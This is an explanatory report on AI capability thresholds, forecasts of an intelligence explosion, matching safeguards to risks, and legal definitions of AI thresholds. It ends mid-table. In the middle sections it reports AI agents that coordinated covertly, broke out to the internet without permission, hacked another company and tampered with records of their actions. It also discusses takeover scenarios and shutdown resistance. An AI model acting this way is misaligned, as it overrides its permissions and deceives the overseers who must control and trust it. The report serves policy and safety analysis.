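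A superintelligence could fail both tests of independence, which are covering its own costs and running without people. It could probably cover its costs if its owner gave it a bank account and let it trade, since it is supposed to excel at running a business, but the owner might do neither. To run without people, it would need robots to keep the power on. Its intelligence would help it design the robots, but it would still need a working factory to build them.

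### Could a superintelligence do AI research?

Superintelligence implies AGI almost by definition, because it requires the same broad abilities at a higher level. But a system could be superb in "virtually all" domains, and so count as superintelligent, yet fall short of the AGI score because it had no lasting memory.

More substantially, superintelligence seems to imply recursive AI. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this implication, and is probably right about the ability to do research. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, but AI research would be a strange one, because it relies heavily on coding and mathematics, where AI is already strong.

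Recursive AI requires more than outdoing people at AI research. The system has to build something markedly better than existing AI, including itself. If current methods have a limit and a superintelligence is already close to it, it could outdo every human researcher and still fail. It would also need chips, time for large experiments, and a way to tell that a successor was better, which gets difficult once people can no longer judge the answers. And it would have to run the whole process without people, whereas a system that only answers questions could count as a superintelligence. A system that met these requirements would still have the capability if its owner banned it from building a successor or if it refused to build one.

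The table shows whether a system that passes the threshold on the left must also pass the others.

| If a system is… | …must it be AGI? | …superintelligence? | …recursive AI? | …self-sustaining AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | – | No. Human level is enough | No. An educated adult can't run an AI laboratory | No. Its owner may pay the bills |
| Superintelligence | Nearly always | – | Not quite. It could probably do the research, but might lack chips or be unable to surpass itself | No. It may lack money, robots and factories |
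| Recursive AI | No. It may lack hearing or everyday memory | No. Its gains may dwindle or stay within AI research | – | No. People may supply its chips and power |
| Self-sustaining AI | No. Simple replicators persist | No, for the same reason | No. It can copy itself without improving | – |

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

The table covers only what must be true, not what is likely to happen after AGI. *From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which can operate at the same time and reinforce one another.

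The first is scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, companies' spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. It's much less clear how much capability each tenfold increase adds. More computing power lets a system search through more possibilities, but brute-force search fails even at chess unless something narrows down the moves to consider.

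The second route is a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's approach won't reach even human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They treat these additions as refinements. A new paradigm would be something like a completely new architecture or training method, and almost nobody can predict when one will come.

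The third route is a collective of AGIs that divide up the work and coordinate, much as a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one member. People could design such a group, or it could emerge from a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. Researchers have a poor understanding of how abilities emerge in such groups.

The fourth is recursive improvement, which the paper divides into three mechanisms. AI can write better code and designs for its successors. It can produce data that makes them more capable, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, with no change to its design. A group of AIs can also specialise, save resources, and reinvest the savings in a larger, more specialised group. We have no historical record to use in forecasting how recursive improvement would go.

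Recursive AI is one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are building bigger systems, finding a better architecture and organising AGIs into large teams, and people could stay in charge of the research in all three. AI would surely help them, but it would not have to meet the threshold for recursive AI first. If a rule is triggered only by recursive AI, superintelligence could arrive by another route without triggering it.

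Seven bottlenecks could slow or stop progress along these routes:

| Bottleneck | What goes wrong | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data runs out | Simulations, self-play, data that AI generates |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Neural networks | Current methods can't reach AGI at all | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
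| Harder research | Easy discoveries run out | Better hypotheses and cheaper AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction, or large collectives |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough | AI that helps to create and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

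The obstacle in the last row may be a sensible safety policy, so "overcome" is an odd word for it. The data problem looks less serious than it once did, because a developer with more computing power can generate more data. However, naive training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. Genewein and colleagues single out evaluation as one of the most plausible barriers to recursive improvement. Difficulty with evaluation would affect the other routes too, since it's hard to improve something deliberately if you can't measure it.

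### How long might the gap be?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, models the time between AGI and superintelligence. Capability, *x*, starts at 0 in 2026 and can't exceed 1. AGI is at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80. If AI gives no help with research, progress slows as the remaining improvements get harder:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{(1-x)^2}{24}$$

The first stretch takes 24 years, so AGI arrives in 2050, roughly when experts had predicted in surveys. By then, progress has slowed to a quarter of its original speed, and by the time superintelligence arrives, it has slowed to one twenty-fifth of that original speed. The second stretch, from AGI to superintelligence, therefore takes 72 years.

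The model then adds feedback, so that a more capable AI makes research more productive half a year later. The scenarios below differ only in the strength of this feedback. The last column shows how long the process amplifies itself, which it does while the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

| Feedback strength | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years | Self-amplifying phase |
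|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 | None |
| 0.5 (weak) | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | None |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | Ends before AGI |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | Ends between the two |
| 15 (strong) | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 | Continues past superintelligence |

Weak feedback brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22, because small gains accumulate over the longer period. The third scenario is the most useful for separating the thresholds, because self-amplification starts and finishes before AGI, yet superintelligence still takes almost another 12 years. In the weak-feedback scenario, AI eventually reaches both AGI and superintelligence without any self-amplification.

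These figures are not forecasts, because no one has yet directly measured the feedback strength, how fast research gets harder, or how much of each gain survives the development process. The positions of the thresholds are also arbitrary. With no feedback, moving superintelligence from 0.80 to 0.70 would shorten the gap from 72 years to 32, and moving it to 0.90 would lengthen it to 192. A fast pace, such as METR found at Anthropic, is not enough to identify the right row. More money and people can produce fast progress even when feedback is weak, and a self-amplifying process may look ordinary at first.

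The half-year gap also depends on having enough chips and power stations to avoid any delay. In a separate part of the paper, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. On those assumptions, the strong-feedback gap would stay under half a year only if, when AGI arrived, the world already had about 90 times the computing power that AGI needs. With eight times as much, the gap would be about ten years. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a hardware shortage could delay superintelligence long after AGI, even if the software for both were ready at about the same time.

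Checking each company separately may miss self-amplification. In another scenario, three developers each have feedback too weak to amplify itself, but they learn so much from one another that the group as a whole is self-amplifying. The group takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for a set of more secretive laboratories.

### Forecasts for different thresholds

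Forecasts can seem to disagree because they concern different thresholds. Clark's forecast is for AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. TechRadar's *'You would be able to say to it'* quotes a form of the forecast in which someone tells the system to make a better version of itself and it does the rest. That is close to recursive AI, although a person still gives the order. Clark expects a proof of concept with a smaller model sooner, because the leading models are much more expensive and harder to improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds an earlier figure of 30% by 2027.

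*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives separate forecasts for two milestones. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather have only its AI systems doing research than the best human team in the world without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating" AI, is better than the top experts at virtually all tasks. This second milestone resembles Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence but falls short of DeepMind's organisational threshold. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts even a superhuman AI researcher as a form of superintelligence, so "superintelligence in 2027" can refer to a system that is exceptional only at AI research.

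| Threshold | Forecast | Source (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Clark, May |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz, November |
| Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November |
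| At least as good as the top experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel, November |
| Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds | Cotra, November |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Possible within five years, more likely than not within ten | Planned Obsolescence, January |

Cotra's two forecasts are years apart, which fits the idea that a superintelligence could arrive before the robots it would need to survive alone. But we can't subtract one forecast from the other to get the length of time between the two events. The January forecast is Cotra's own view and was made ten months before METR's report on Anthropic. The November forecast is what Cotra calls a "naive extrapolation", and it depends on each speed-up leading to another.

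METR's report was also the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast by November as they now infer. Such a large miss is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also a reason to be cautious about the model's forecasts.

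In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the Lifland forecast, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a person can think an early explosion is a real possibility and still expect people to be needed for another decade or more.

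### Are they points on one continuum?

Some people think these thresholds shouldn't be separated so sharply, because AI is becoming more capable along a continuum and AGI, recursive AI and superintelligence are names for regions of it. *From AGI to ASI* treats AGI and superintelligence this way. Mowshowitz argues that a superhuman AI researcher would soon build AI that could do everything else, and that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one identifiable moment. If all this happened within a few months, separate thresholds would hardly help anyone trying to respond.

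Chojecki puts nearly everything on a single scale, from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. The index is a weighted geometric mean of ten scores, including autonomy, generality, memory, self-revision, embodiment and economic output. The scale also includes a measure of how much capability a system gains from the resources it chooses to spend on itself, and a test of whether it can maintain and expand its abilities without help. Chojecki proves that a level 3 agent will eventually reach level 5 if certain conditions hold, including fast enough self-improvement. The proof makes the step from recursion to superintelligence a precise claim, but applying it to a real system requires showing that the system meets the conditions and continues to meet them.

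A single index also hides which thresholds a system has passed. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine of the abilities and 0.01 on embodiment has an index of about 0.57, the same as a system that scores 0.57 on all ten. The first might be a brilliant researcher with almost no control over the physical world, and the second a robot that is mediocre at everything. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a single scale, *x*, but defines it by how much more cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, and specifically denies that it is a universal measure of intelligence.

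The continuum view is most convincing about timing. General ability helps with research, earning money and controlling robots, so progress towards one threshold will often be progress towards the others. But the claim that AI will pass them at almost the same time depends on a forecast about feedback, hardware and data from outside AI research. If the feedback is weak or chips run short, AI could pass some of the thresholds years before the others.

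## Matching each threshold to a risk and a safeguard

If AI might pass these thresholds years apart, a single safeguard for all four would come too early for some dangers and too late for others. Each threshold signals something different, so each calls for different preparations:

| Threshold | New danger | Why it arises | What people need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Many at once, none specific to it | AI can stand in for people in most mental work | Support for displaced workers, and people who still understand important systems |
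| Recursive AI | Progress outruns oversight, and power concentrates in one developer | Research no longer waits for researchers | Monitoring inside AI companies, secure model weights, informed outsiders |
| Self-sustaining AI | Shutdown stops working as a remedy | The system can move to other computers and pay for them | Limits on what AI can reach, and ways to find and stop copies |
| Superintelligence | People can't tell whether its work is sound | The work is beyond the best experts | Checks that don't depend on following its reasoning |

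AGI is the hardest threshold to match with a risk, because its effects depend so much on who uses it. Keep the Future Human describes a hypothetical AGI that designs treatments, manages clinical trials and schedules staff for several hospitals at once, and another that hacks and blackmails thousands of people for a crime syndicate. A basic income might help hospital workers who lost their jobs to the first, but it wouldn't stop the hacking and blackmail.

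Recursive AI poses a more specific risk, which is that people lose oversight of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates of how strongly AI progress feeds on itself to project the possible effects of full automation. If no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A government office that inspected new models once a year would then have to review ten years' worth of progress at today's pace in each inspection. The estimates are very uncertain and come from only three areas of AI research. But even at a slower pace, people would lose some oversight, because those who no longer do the research would have fewer chances to notice faults and might forget how to fix them.

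Power could also concentrate quickly. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions. A state with access to such a workforce might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

A recursive AI may still run on chips that somebody else controls, so its owner or a government can cut the power. This doesn't work against a self-sustaining AI, because deleting the original doesn't stop copies that cover their own costs elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from level 0, with no signs of trouble, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Its seven warning signs include resisting shutdown and acquiring resources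 without permission. Limits on access have to be in place well before level 5.

People might be able to switch off a superintelligence but not know when they should. One popular plan is to have each generation of AI keep the next one loyal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre criticises this plan in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since updated). He compares it to a fern that relies on a first-grader, who instructs a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors, who is unlikely to act in the fern's interest. The analogy is a little unfair, since developers can test each generation of AI before relying on it. But small errors add up. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the original aim, the aim would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Developers should therefore try out their checks on weaker systems, whose mistakes people can still recognise.

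### Pandemics and cyberattacks before AGI

Pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI, two of the seven kinds that Hendrycks and colleagues list, could arrive before AGI because neither needs the full range of human abilities. A system that can't hear or remember last week's conversations would lose up to 20% of the AGI score for those weaknesses, but it can still help to design a virus.

A model could provide useful help even earlier, because a person with a laboratory and some training may need help with only a few of the steps in making a pathogen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore looks for the level of capability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. This test compares people with and without the model, whereas definitions of AGI usually compare the model with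 a person. A model that is worse than a trained biologist at every task could still make a beginner much more dangerous.

Chan and colleagues describe a cyberattack that AI agents have already carried out. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to be working separately on security tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack probably didn't require AGI, at least by the AGI score's definition, because leading models still seemed to lack long-term memory.

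AGI is therefore a poor trigger for safeguards against misuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend basing policy on specific high-stakes capabilities instead. They point out that a system could fall short of AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car, yet still threaten national security.

It's harder to say how much help is too much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently. A usable threshold would need a number, such as the difference the model makes to the share of beginners who complete a set of laboratory tasks.

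### Would AI have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would bring about their own end too. If a misaligned AI tried to take over, it would probably take steps to depend less on people. Some of those steps might be visible, so people can watch for them.

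The argument applies to AIs that want to keep running and understand what they depend on. It doesn't cover an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, an AI that overestimates how long its robots could keep the power on, or a person who uses AI to make a pathogen and doesn't care who survives.

Even where the argument works, it offers most people little protection. If AI still depended on 50 million people, for example, that would be only about 0.6% of the world's population. An AI that needed only those people, and whoever grew their food, would have no practical reason to spare the rest.

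Cotra also accepts that a takeover could come before AIs are self-sufficient. AIs might control the world while still depending on people for essential physical work, as a dictator depends on farmers and soldiers. They might also manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure they lacked, perhaps in secret. She therefore rejects waiting until an AI population is obviously self-sufficient before introducing measures to control AI. Self-sufficiency is a useful milestone for forecasting extinction, but it could come too late to serve as a warning of takeover.

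### Three proposals

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test for three earlier proposals about when AI becomes dangerous and what to do about it. The first came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe two thresholds and what developers should be able to do by the time they reach each one:

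| Threshold | What it means | What developers should be able to do by then |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates most research and engineering | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Understand how they train, test and safeguard their AI; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
| AI can dramatically speed up progress to catastrophic capabilities | It could get there within about a year, with a handful of ordinarily skilled people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train leading models | Tell their government quickly about new catastrophic risks; stop people and AI systems from stealing their software |

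A company could reach the first threshold while people still directed its research, which would leave it well short of recursive AI. The safeguard against misuse of computing power is the most relevant to OpenAI's agents, which used the company's resources for something nobody had asked them to do.

The measures against theft matter more once AI can improve itself, because a stolen model could keep becoming more dangerous for months or years. But AI may never reach the second threshold, and Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a regulator who wanted a trigger would have to add one.

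Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, start from the harm instead. They rate a loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to stop), which gives three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and falls below the level of damage at which the US government treats an event as national.
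- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation, since there is no sign that it did damage on a national scale. The two ratings also help separate superintelligence from self-sustaining AI. A superintelligence that gave bad advice could do enormous harm even if people could switch it off in a minute. A self-sustaining program that sent spam would do much less harm but might be almost impossible to remove.

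Researchers don't yet have a good understanding of which abilities lead to a loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on where people use an AI system, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a shop could let an AI customer-service agent issue refunds of up to $50 without giving it access to the shop's bank account. Such limits would help even if developers learned to give AI the right goals, because a system with good goals can still malfunction.

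According to Aguirre, the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two need much more careful management. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three face the strictest legal liability.

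OpenAI's agents come fairly close to this combination, since they acted by themselves and were skilled enough to break into another company. The approach also helps explain why AGI alone is a poor alarm, because an AGI that only answers questions lacks autonomy. However, a programmer can quickly turn such a system into an agent, so its lower rating may not last. A narrow tool for designing viruses could also be catastrophic, even without autonomy. Aguirre deals with that case separately, through strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public.

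### What AI researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

| View | Number of researchers |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
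| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 of 25 |
| AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 of 25 |
| Some scepticism about explosive growth, for technical reasons | 16 of 25 |
| Concern about concentration of power | 6 of 25 |
| Companies will keep models that can do AI research for internal use | 10 of the 20 with a clear answer |
| Companies will release such models publicly | 4 of the 20 with a clear answer |

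At least 11 people must have both ranked automated research among the most serious risks and expressed some doubt about explosive growth. Academics were generally more sceptical than researchers at the companies. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, with 17 of 25 people expecting companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for themselves.

The researchers disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A more precise limit is easier to enforce but may be less closely tied to the danger. A test score, for example, is precise, but developers could reach it without any runaway progress, and falling short of it would not rule runaway progress out. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five people clearly preferred transparency,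 such as requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is, and these numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some of the people they invited by searching for papers on intelligence explosions or asking participants for recommendations. One author coded the interviews alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers into categories.

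Opinion may also have changed since then. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

### How early must the trigger be?

One interviewee worried that a red line set too early could hold back useful development, while one set too late would be useless. Some arithmetic helps to find the right place. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to build, work has to start when the capability is at this fraction of the dangerous level:

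$$2^{-L/d}$$

METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a person. Field reports that this length has doubled about every six months since 2019, and that some analysts put the doubling time at about four months since 2024. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours. Work on the safeguard would have to start when AI could complete tasks of these lengths:

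| Time to build the safeguard | If task length doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 3.5 years | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |

The longer delays are realistic. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. In this example, it would therefore already be too late to start on a safeguard that takes three and a half years, and probably too late to start on one that takes two.

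People who had missed the trigger would have to build the safeguard faster, restrict use of the AI, or slow its development. If slower development raised the doubling time from four months to a year, the trigger for a safeguard that takes a year to build would rise from 20 hours to 80.

The table is optimistic in two ways. It assumes steady doubling, but with recursive AI each doubling might take less time than the last. If the first took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, four would fit into a year instead of three, and the trigger for a one-year safeguard would fall from 20 hours to 10. The table also assumes that everyone notices the trigger immediately. If testing a model, checking the result and arguing about it took four months, at least one more doubling would happen in the meantime.

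An early trigger is easier to measure, because researchers have trouble building reliable tests from tasks that take several days. It also causes more false alarms, so it makes sense to start with less demanding steps, such as monitoring and planning, and leave the more demanding ones until later. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend strengthening controls gradually as AI does more of the research.

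But a trigger set well below the dangerous level will usually go off when nothing seems wrong, so developers will be tempted to move it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

### Does diffusion matter more than capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability is the right thing to monitor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects depend on how it spreads through companies and institutions, which they expect to take decades. People would have time to adapt and could decide how much power to give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences close to where the harm would happen. An email filter can catch phishing messages, while the model that writes such a message often can't distinguish it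 from ordinary marketing.

They are right that some dangers come only from widespread use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives two examples: a subtle flaw that spreads everywhere through a dominant model, and AI agents that set off a chain of failures in financial markets. Tests of a single model can't predict these effects. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warns that capability alone isn't enough to judge risk, and would take the surroundings and the likely harm into account. A model that can exploit old software is a much greater threat to a hospital that hasn't updated its computers for years than to one that keeps them up to date.

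The objection is weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption of AI. A company can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as it is ready. Cotra expects little delay across the AI industry, because it is lightly regulated and its culture favours new technology. An attacker doesn't have to wait for wide adoption either. As Chan and colleagues point out, viruses copy themselves and spread, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one by one. Slow diffusion makes the danger worse here because it delays the defence.

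For AGI, however, the objection is mostly right, because AI can't put an accountant out of work until somebody uses it for accounting. Adaptation can also move the other thresholds. Google DeepMind expects to revise its capability thresholds as society's infrastructure changes. For instance, if companies learned to fix software flaws within hours, an AI would have to be much better at finding them to pose the same threat.

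## Writing a threshold into a law, contract or treaty

A company can revise its own thresholds by publishing a new document. A law, contract or treaty binds people who may want different answers about whether a threshold has been met, so its drafter has to settle more in advance: the threshold, the evidence that would show someone has crossed it, who will certify the crossing, what the consequence is, and how the definition can be changed later.

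### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from beginning to end:

| Date | How the two companies treated AGI |
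|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition is the one in OpenAI's charter |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| February 2026 | The definition and the process stay the same |
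| April 2026 | Payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

The $100 billion was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. That makes sense in a contract, because it protects investors from losing their rights before they are paid, but it has little to do with intelligence. It was also less exact than it looks, because the test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate the profit, and someone would have had to judge a forecast.

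The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. The new terms, as Microsoft (2025) set them out, also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Only revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud still depended on the verdict alone. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before any declaration, it would face limits on computing power, which can be measured from logs.

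Six months later the companies gave up on the threshold. Under the current terms, set out in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. Dates and a payment cap work better in the contract because both companies can easily tell when they have been reached. Legislators can't adopt this solution so easily, because a date doesn't track how dangerous a model is.

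### Choosing a threshold and a word for it

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the language of US federal agencies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers all AI, including a program that sorts email. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. One of those definitions, included in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, with no minimum level of ability. A January 2025 order in the same collection relies on this definition.

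This may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Trump's reason for preferring the new term: "It's not artificial, it's super." Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

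A statute that defines its own terms is safe from a change in their ordinary meaning, because a court will use the definition in the text. Documents that rely on the ordinary meaning are at more risk. Suppose a contractor promises an agency that it will not supply "superintelligence". In Bostrom's sense, the promise does not restrict the contractor today, but in the agency's vocabulary it rules out supplying any AI at all. A campaign could face the same problem if its bill banned "superintelligence" without defining it, since the ban would cover either machines far beyond human ability or even spam filters, depending on the meaning used. A drafter can avoid the problem with a neutral label, such as "covered system", and a definition that applies only to that law.

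A legal definition can set a threshold far from a term's usual meaning. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control. Because the system need only match human performance in most domains, the required ability is close to AGI and well below the usual definitions of superintelligence. The self-modification condition comes from the ideas of recursive self-improvement and loss of control. The definition might therefore cover a human-level agent that could retrain itself, but it would exclude a highly capable system that only answered questions.

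The bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to have these features, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving out a piece of software. But its main duty, to submit a system to the Department of Energy for testing before release, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not they have these features. The definition of superintelligence matters mostly for what the department has to study and plan for. This is sensible, because a vague definition causes much less trouble in a planning duty than in a rule enforced by fines. Congress used the term AGI in a similar way in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee to look ahead at advanced AI, including AGI.

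The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody could enforce this text, and it wasn't written to be enforced. It doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree, or whether "all humans" means each person separately or people working together. Those gaps probably helped it collect signatures, because people could support the goal without agreeing on a test.

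### Compute and revenue as evidence

The main existing laws rely on proxies rather than any of the four thresholds. A proxy is a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing the legislator cares about.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Main duties above $500 million a year |
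| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Presumed systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No threshold |

Parts of these laws come close to the four thresholds. The EU defines a general-purpose model partly by its generality and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which resembles the definition of AGI without the comparison to people. SB 53 lists evading its developer's or user's control as one way a model could cause a catastrophe, which overlaps with self-sustaining AI. But neither law requires anyone to show that a system is as able as an adult or could pay its own running costs.

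SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the companies. A large developer has to publish how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and then follow what it has published. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its promises without deciding what the right threshold is. But a company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it is unlikely to be penalised.

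The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Two inspectors with the same logs should also get about the same count, which nobody can promise for an AGI score. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the total, which makes it harder for a developer to evade the limit by stopping the original run just below it and continuing the training as fine-tuning.

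A revenue threshold has a different purpose, which is to spare universities and small firms the paperwork. Revenue is a fair guide to who can afford a compliance department, but it doesn't reliably show who is building dangerous models. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and still escape the heavier duties in California.

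Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as algorithms improve. At the rate in *From AGI to ASI*, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could then be matched in two years by one that needs about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which a law with a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> will not cover.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once it passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on its capabilities, its reach or an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This allows a quick initial classification and a slower, better-informed one, although the second depends on officials being willing to use a power that companies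 will dispute.

### Who certifies a crossing?

Somebody has to apply the definition, and every candidate has a weakness:

| Certifier | Real or proposed example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
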